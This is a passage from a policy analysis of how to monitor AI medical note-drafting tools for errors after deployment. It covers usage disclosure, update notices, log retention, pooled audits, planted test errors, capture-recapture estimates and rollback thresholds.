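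For most kinds of AI harm, such figures don't exist or aren't public, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Collecting them should cost little, because many developers already count usage to bill their customers. Deciding what to count is harder. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm, and a note that mentions no drugs gives no opportunity for a wrong dose. If the tool spread to physiotherapy clinics, the number of notes would rise much faster than the number of doses, so the rate of dose errors per note would fall even if the tool had not improved. Counting only drafts that contain a dose avoids this problem.

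Developers may object that usage figures reveal their market share. They could publish a range instead, but a range of 1 to 3 million notes leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of three, which could hide a doubling. A reasonable compromise is to give the regulator exact figures each month and publish them after a delay. A developer can publish its own figures now, but it would give rivals information and get none back, so wide disclosure probably needs a law.

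### Notices of updates and changed conditions

Analysts also need to know when a product or its surroundings changed. The quarterly reports that Babic and colleagues propose would each cover both concept drift and covariate shift. When it is unclear whether a change is substantial, the manufacturer should report it. Babic and colleagues would have the FDA propose performance measures in draft guidance and ask industry to comment. They also suggest that regulators request results for different demographic groups.

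A quarterly report suits gradual changes, such as a tool's spread to new kinds of clinic, but it is too slow for updates. In the three months after the faulty update, the note-drafting tool would write about 2,500 wrong doses, twice the usual number, and these would seriously injure about five patients. The developer should notify the regulator and the hospitals on the day it releases an update. The notice could give the new version number, the parts that changed, the release date at each hospital, and the error rates of both versions on the same recordings. Of these, the error rates would take the most work to produce.

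A company may not know when a supplier has changed the AI model in its product. According to Covington, the FDA's discussion paper makes the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, even if another company supplies the model. The agency asks whether contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect a supplier's updates. A large manufacturer might negotiate advance notice, but a small one buying access to a popular model has little bargaining power. A law requiring model suppliers to give notice of updates would help both.

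According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering several ways to control changes. The lightest would have the manufacturer document a change in its own quality records, and the strictest would require the FDA's authorisation before release. A middle option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA agrees in advance to certain changes and to how the manufacturer will test them. Internal documentation alone wouldn't help a hospital trying to work out why errors had increased.

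Rules based on updates also miss changes that nobody made deliberately. Lenz notes that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative AI device's performance can drift without a design change. This is the best reason to keep the quarterly report as well.

Babic and colleagues also discuss labels, similar to those on food, that describe the patients whose data a developer used to train and test a model. American rules already require similar information for predictive tools in certified health record software. A hospital could learn from a label that its patients differ from those in the tests, but not that the model's accuracy had since fallen.

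### How long to keep logs, and who can read them

Investigating a wrong dose requires the recording, the draft, the signed note and a record of which version of the AI was in use. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were in place. These can show why a developer released a faulty update.

The EU's AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. American device manufacturers must keep their file on each reportable event for two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer. That file exists only if somebody has noticed the event, so the rule doesn't require anyone to keep the far larger number of outputs that nobody has questioned.

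Six months is too short a time to keep recordings when errors are spread thinly. The quarterly audit of the note-drafting tool would probably take more than six months to detect the doubled error rate. If the alarm came after a year and the developer had kept only the last six months of recordings, the developer couldn't check the notes from the first six months. Keeping recordings for at least a year, preferably two, would make it possible to find most of the affected patients.

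Storing recordings is cheap. If each one lasts 15 minutes and takes up 2.7 megabytes, a year's 10 million recordings would fill 27 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing them would cost $540 a month. The greater concern is privacy, because a breach could expose millions of medical conversations. Removing names isn't enough to protect patients, since a voice can identify them. Sidhu and colleagues add that researchers have re-identified people in data with the names removed.

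Developers could reduce the risk by keeping a random 1% of recordings. That would leave 100,000 a year, plenty for an audit, but 99% of wrong doses would have no recording for an investigator to replay. A better compromise is to keep all recordings for a limited time, under the hospitals' control. After that, the developer would keep only the version, the drafted dose, the signed dose and the date. A complaint should stop the deletion of any related records.

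Privacy law permits some of this access. HIPAA, the American health privacy rule, lets hospitals share patient information with the FDA or the manufacturer of an FDA-regulated product for safety monitoring without asking each patient. But the developer would need a different legal basis for access if it had described the note-drafting tool as administrative software. EU privacy law can allow the use of health data to keep medical devices safe, but it forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary. The AI Act lets authorities demand the logs of a high-risk system if the provider controls them.

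Independent researchers have no comparable right. They could analyse the logs on a secure system without copying them, but staff would have to run the system and check what leaves it. Researchers would also need assurance that the developer hadn't edited the logs. As an inexpensive safeguard, the developer could send the regulator a daily hash, a short code calculated from the logs that would no longer match if anyone later altered them.

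### Pooling results

A developer can combine audits from all the hospitals that use its product, but it can't tell whether other companies' products have the same fault. Suppose five companies build note-drafting tools on one model, and each audits 18,000 notes. Each expects 9 wrong doses and finds 12. A result at least that high would occur by chance about a fifth of the time, so none of the companies has much reason to worry. Together they have found 60 errors against 45 expected, and a total at least that high would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

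Pooling works only if the companies count the same things. If one counts a missing dose as an error and another doesn't, the total means little. American patient safety organisations had a similar problem with the national database's formats. Europe may have a different problem. Mengesha and colleagues point out that serious incident reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different authorities, and that the AI Act doesn't require anyone to combine them.

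Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that exchange detailed information may find it easier to avoid competing. Until 2023, American competition authorities had guidelines for healthcare providers that shared information on prices and costs. A third party had to manage the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to combine at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter.

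Error rates are less sensitive than prices, but similar conditions would work badly for AI surveillance. A three-month delay defeats the purpose of an early warning, and there may not be five major suppliers of the underlying models. Companies could instead send their raw results immediately to a regulator or an independent body. If the body found a pattern, it would tell every company using the model what kind of error to look for, without revealing anyone's sales or error rate. The companies would have to do little else beyond agreeing on definitions, but the body would need analysts. Hospitals may also fear that a patient's lawyer could obtain their results, so they would want the kind of legal protection that patient safety organisations offer.

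### Planting known errors

An audit shows how often a tool is wrong, but not how often users catch its errors. Researchers can measure that by planting errors and counting how many of them users catch, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation. Doctors in the simulation sent 35% to 45% of the faulty AI-drafted patient messages without editing them, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

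Airports plant fake threats during real screening with a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report the threat, the system reveals that it was fake, and the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown over four years to 728 screeners at a European airport, where the system was meant to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint.

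Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item in a covert test, enough to raise detection from the average of 79% to about 85%. But screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so their scores overstate how well they detect real ones. Screeners also considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), as cited by Buser and colleagues.

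Measuring one person reliably takes many planted threats. Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They needed 357 to 728 per screener to reach 0.9, which would be preferable if a score could affect someone's job. A doctor who signs 5,000 notes a year would see about five real wrong doses after the faulty update, so planting 100 would mean 20 planted errors for every real one.

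Measuring doctors as a group is much easier. Planting one error at each of the 400 hospitals would measure a catch rate of 30% to within about 4.5 percentage points. If doctors corrected 3,000 real errors that year, the developer could divide 3,000 by 0.3 and estimate that the tool had made 10,000. If the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones and doctors caught 40% of them, the developer would underestimate the total as 7,500. Planting errors would also show whether doctors had become less alert.

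Planted errors might even make people more alert, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12%. The rarity of cancer in normal work probably explains much of the gap, though the radiologists also knew the later session was an experiment.

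Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested planted targets by having students search for letters on a screen (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). In one experiment, the planted targets raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, students who saw planted examples of only one letter didn't get better at finding the other. If this also applies to AI drafts, planting doses ten times too high won't help doctors notice small errors.

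However, the effect may not carry over to professionals. A quarter of what the students saw contained a planted target, compared with 1% to 4% of bags at airports. AuntMinnieEurope's *Priming doesn't work for mammograms, study finds* describes two studies, with 8 and 16 radiologists, that tested whether adding easier cancers helped them find subtle ones. Neither study found a benefit, but studies this small could miss a modest effect. The case for planting errors to measure attention is therefore stronger than the case for planting them to improve it.

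The main ethical problem is that a planted error could hurt someone. Evans and colleagues avoided this by giving the added mammograms fictitious names and keeping them out of the official records. An ethics board approved the study, and the radiologists had agreed to take part. But a doctor reviewing a note has just met the patient and would recognise a fictional one, so the developer would have to change a real draft and rely on software to restore the correct dose when the doctor signed. If doctors missed 280 of 400 planted errors and the software failed to correct 1% of those, about three patients would have a wrong dose in their records. Planting a harmless error, such as the wrong date for a previous visit, would be safer, but doctors may check dates less carefully than doses.

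Many professionals also dislike the idea. In *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, 44% of 153 radiologists and others in the field opposed using fictional patients to monitor performance, while 31% supported it. The main barriers they saw were time away from clinical work (89%), confusion when calling in abnormal results (84%), and fear of legal liability (72%) or discipline (67%). Only 10% of those invited responded, so the survey is a rough guide. A developer could address the fears of liability and discipline by reporting results only for groups of doctors.

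### Capture-recapture

Comparing two incomplete lists of errors is another way to estimate how many errors appear on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and drug safety researchers have used it to estimate how many serious reactions go unrecorded.

Suppose there are N errors, one channel finds n1 of them, another finds n2, and m appear on both lists. If the channels work independently, the first should find the same share of the second channel's errors as of all errors, so m ÷ n2 = n1 ÷ N. Rearranging gives:

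**N = n1 × n2 ÷ m**

Suppose the note-drafting tool produces 2 million drafts containing 2,000 wrong doses. Doctors correct 600 of these errors. A second AI model checks the same drafts against the recordings and finds 1,200, including 360 that doctors also corrected. The estimated total is 600 × 1,200 ÷ 360 = 2,000, which matches the true number. Merging the two lists of errors would give only 1,440 and miss the other 560.

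*Methods for Capture-Recapture Analysis When Cases May Not Be Identified Uniquely* sets out the conditions for this to work with two lists. All errors must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other. Analysts must also be able to tell when two entries describe the same error. The table shows what happens when these conditions fail. The true total is 2,000 in every row.

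| Situation | Doctors find | Second model finds | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The channels are independent | 600 | 1,200 | 360 | 2,000 |
| Both find large errors more easily than small ones | 600 | 1,200 | 510 | 1,412 |
| Doctors can see the second model's warnings | 1,000 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,333 |
| Analysts fail to match a quarter of the shared errors | 600 | 1,200 | 270 | 2,667 |

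Errors that look plausible make the situation in the second row likely. That row assumes that half the errors are large and half are small. Doctors catch 55% of the large errors and 5% of the small ones, while the second model catches 90% and 30%. The estimate is almost 30% too low, even though the two channels work separately. Applying the formula to each size group gives 1,000 errors in each and removes the bias, but only if the analyst knows that size matters.

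*The applications of capture-recapture models to epidemiological data* distinguishes this kind of dependence from the kind in the third row, where one list directly affects the other. It also describes statistical models that allow for dependence when there are several lists. These models cannot reveal errors that every channel is bound to miss, such as an interpreter's failure to translate a symptom.

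The timing of the checks also matters. A pharmacist sees only the doses that the doctor failed to correct, so no error can be on both their lists, and the formula divides by zero. When there are few errors, analysts use Chapman's version, (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1. It always gives an answer, but the answer is meaningless if no error can be on both lists.

A developer that already keeps both lists can use capture-recapture without outside help and at little cost, but people have to confirm that the entries are real errors. A random audit is better where it is affordable, because it doesn't require the lists to be independent. Capture-recapture is more useful for serious injuries, which are too rare for a small random sample to catch reliably but may appear in both hospital records and reports to the regulator.

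### Acting on an alarm

An alarm helps patients only if someone acts on it, so a developer should decide how many errors will trigger each response. It should do this before it sees the results, because afterward it will be tempted to explain away bad ones. It could put these thresholds in its predetermined change control plan, so that the FDA could object to them before the release.

The right response to an alarm depends partly on how often alarms are false. Suppose 1 update in 20 doubles the error rate, and the developer audits 18,000 notes after each update. As before, the audit has a 79% chance of detecting a doubling and a 4% chance of a false alarm. Out of 1,000 updates, it would raise an alarm for about 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 38 of the 950 sound ones, so about half of the alarms would be real.

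The next table shows the yearly number of serious injuries from wrong doses under each response, assuming, as before, that doctors writing their own notes would cause 15.

| Response | If the update doubled the error rate | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the update | 20 | 10 |
| Restore the previous version | 10 | 10 |
| Withdraw the tool | 15 | 15 |

If the alarm has a 50% chance of being real, keeping the update and withdrawing the tool both lead to an average of 15 injuries a year, while restoring the previous version (a rollback) leads to 10. However, a rollback also undoes anything the update fixed. If the update prevented two other serious injuries a year, a rollback would be worthwhile only if the alarm had more than a 20% chance of being real. The threshold for a rollback should therefore be much lower than for withdrawal.

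Software has a major advantage over hardware because developers can roll it back to an earlier version. Replacing a hip implant in thousands of patients would mean operating on each of them, but in April 2025 OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT's users to the previous GPT-4o. A developer can do this only if the old version still runs. Developers that rely on another company's model need a contract that keeps the old model available for some time after each update.

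A hospital usually can't restore an earlier version by itself, so its only choice may be to stop using the tool. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, advises that staff who oversee a high-risk system must have the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate it. Contracts could also let hospitals return to the previous version without waiting for the developer.

A rollback doesn't correct the notes that doctors have already signed. If the alarm came after six months, the developer would have 5 million notes to check, about 5,000 of them with a wrong dose. A second model that flagged 90% of wrong doses and 1% of correct ones would leave people with about 54,500 notes to review. At five minutes each, the review would take roughly 4,500 hours, and people could do it only if the recordings still existed.

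Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts create a lot of work for the people who check them, and staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. American manufacturers must also tell the FDA within ten working days if they correct a device to reduce a risk to health. This can make them reluctant to roll back a device as a precaution, because the rollback could look like an admission of a fault. The FDA could reduce this concern by treating rollbacks under an agreed plan as routine.

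### The design choices

Developers can adopt many of these measures alone, particularly those that use their own logs. Law is necessary where a measure depends on rivals or model suppliers, gives outsiders access to records, or protects people from punishment. It may also be necessary where a careful developer would look worse than one that didn't check. The table includes the main choices about triggers and reporters. The evidence ratings are judgements, and almost none of the evidence comes from tests of these measures on AI products.

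| Design choice | Defect it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Main objection | Developer alone, or law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report near misses | AI laws mostly wait for harm | Moderate: device rules already cover them, but their benefit is hard to measure | Too many reports | Developer can log them; law for reporting |
| Report error rates as well as events | Single cases don't reveal thinly spread errors | Moderate: Britain and the EU require trend reports on devices | Someone has to measure the rate | Developer can publish them; law for consistency |
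| Put a report button in the product | Users don't know where to report | Moderate: consumers mostly complain to the seller | Reports may stop at the company | Developer; law to make it pass on serious reports |
| Protect people who report | Fear of blame | Mixed: aviation attracts many reports, but a railway scheme struggled | Doesn't help people who haven't noticed an error | Law |
| Penalise companies that fail to check | Developers have reasons not to look | Weak: mostly an argument from incentives | Hard to define an adequate check | Law |
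| Disclose usage by version | Counts of reports aren't rates | Strong: missing usage figures have repeatedly left device reports ambiguous | Reveals market share | Developer can start; law for wide disclosure |
| Announce updates on release | Nobody can link a rise in errors to a change | Moderate: follows from how investigations work, but untested | Frequent updates produce too many notices | Developer for its own product; law or contract for model suppliers |
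| Report changed conditions of use each quarter | Drift has no date and no single patient | Weak: Babic and colleagues propose it but haven't tested it | "Substantial" change is vague | Developer can start; law for consistency |
| Keep logs for at least a year | Evidence disappears before anyone investigates | Moderate: missing records have left the causes of AI incidents unclear | Privacy | Developer with hospitals' agreement; law for investigators' access |
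| Audit random samples | Users overlook plausible-looking errors | Strong for measuring errors; little evidence on patients' outcomes | Finds only the errors that auditors look for | Developer with hospitals' agreement; law to make it compulsory |
| Pool results across companies | Products may share a faulty model | Moderate: registries that compare many brands have exposed faulty implants | Competition and confidentiality | Law, or an independent body with clear legal permission |
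| Plant known errors | Nobody knows how many errors users miss | Moderate for measuring attention, as Buser and colleagues found; mixed for improving it | A planted error could reach a patient | Developer, with consent and ethical review |
| Use capture-recapture | Even combined lists are incomplete | Moderate: established in other fields, but little tested on AI errors | Dependence between channels biases the estimate | Developer for its own lists; law to link hospital and regulator records |
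| Set alarm thresholds and a rollback plan in advance | Warnings don't lead to action | Weak: a few cases show that rollback can be quick | False alarms | Developer; law to compel a reluctant one |
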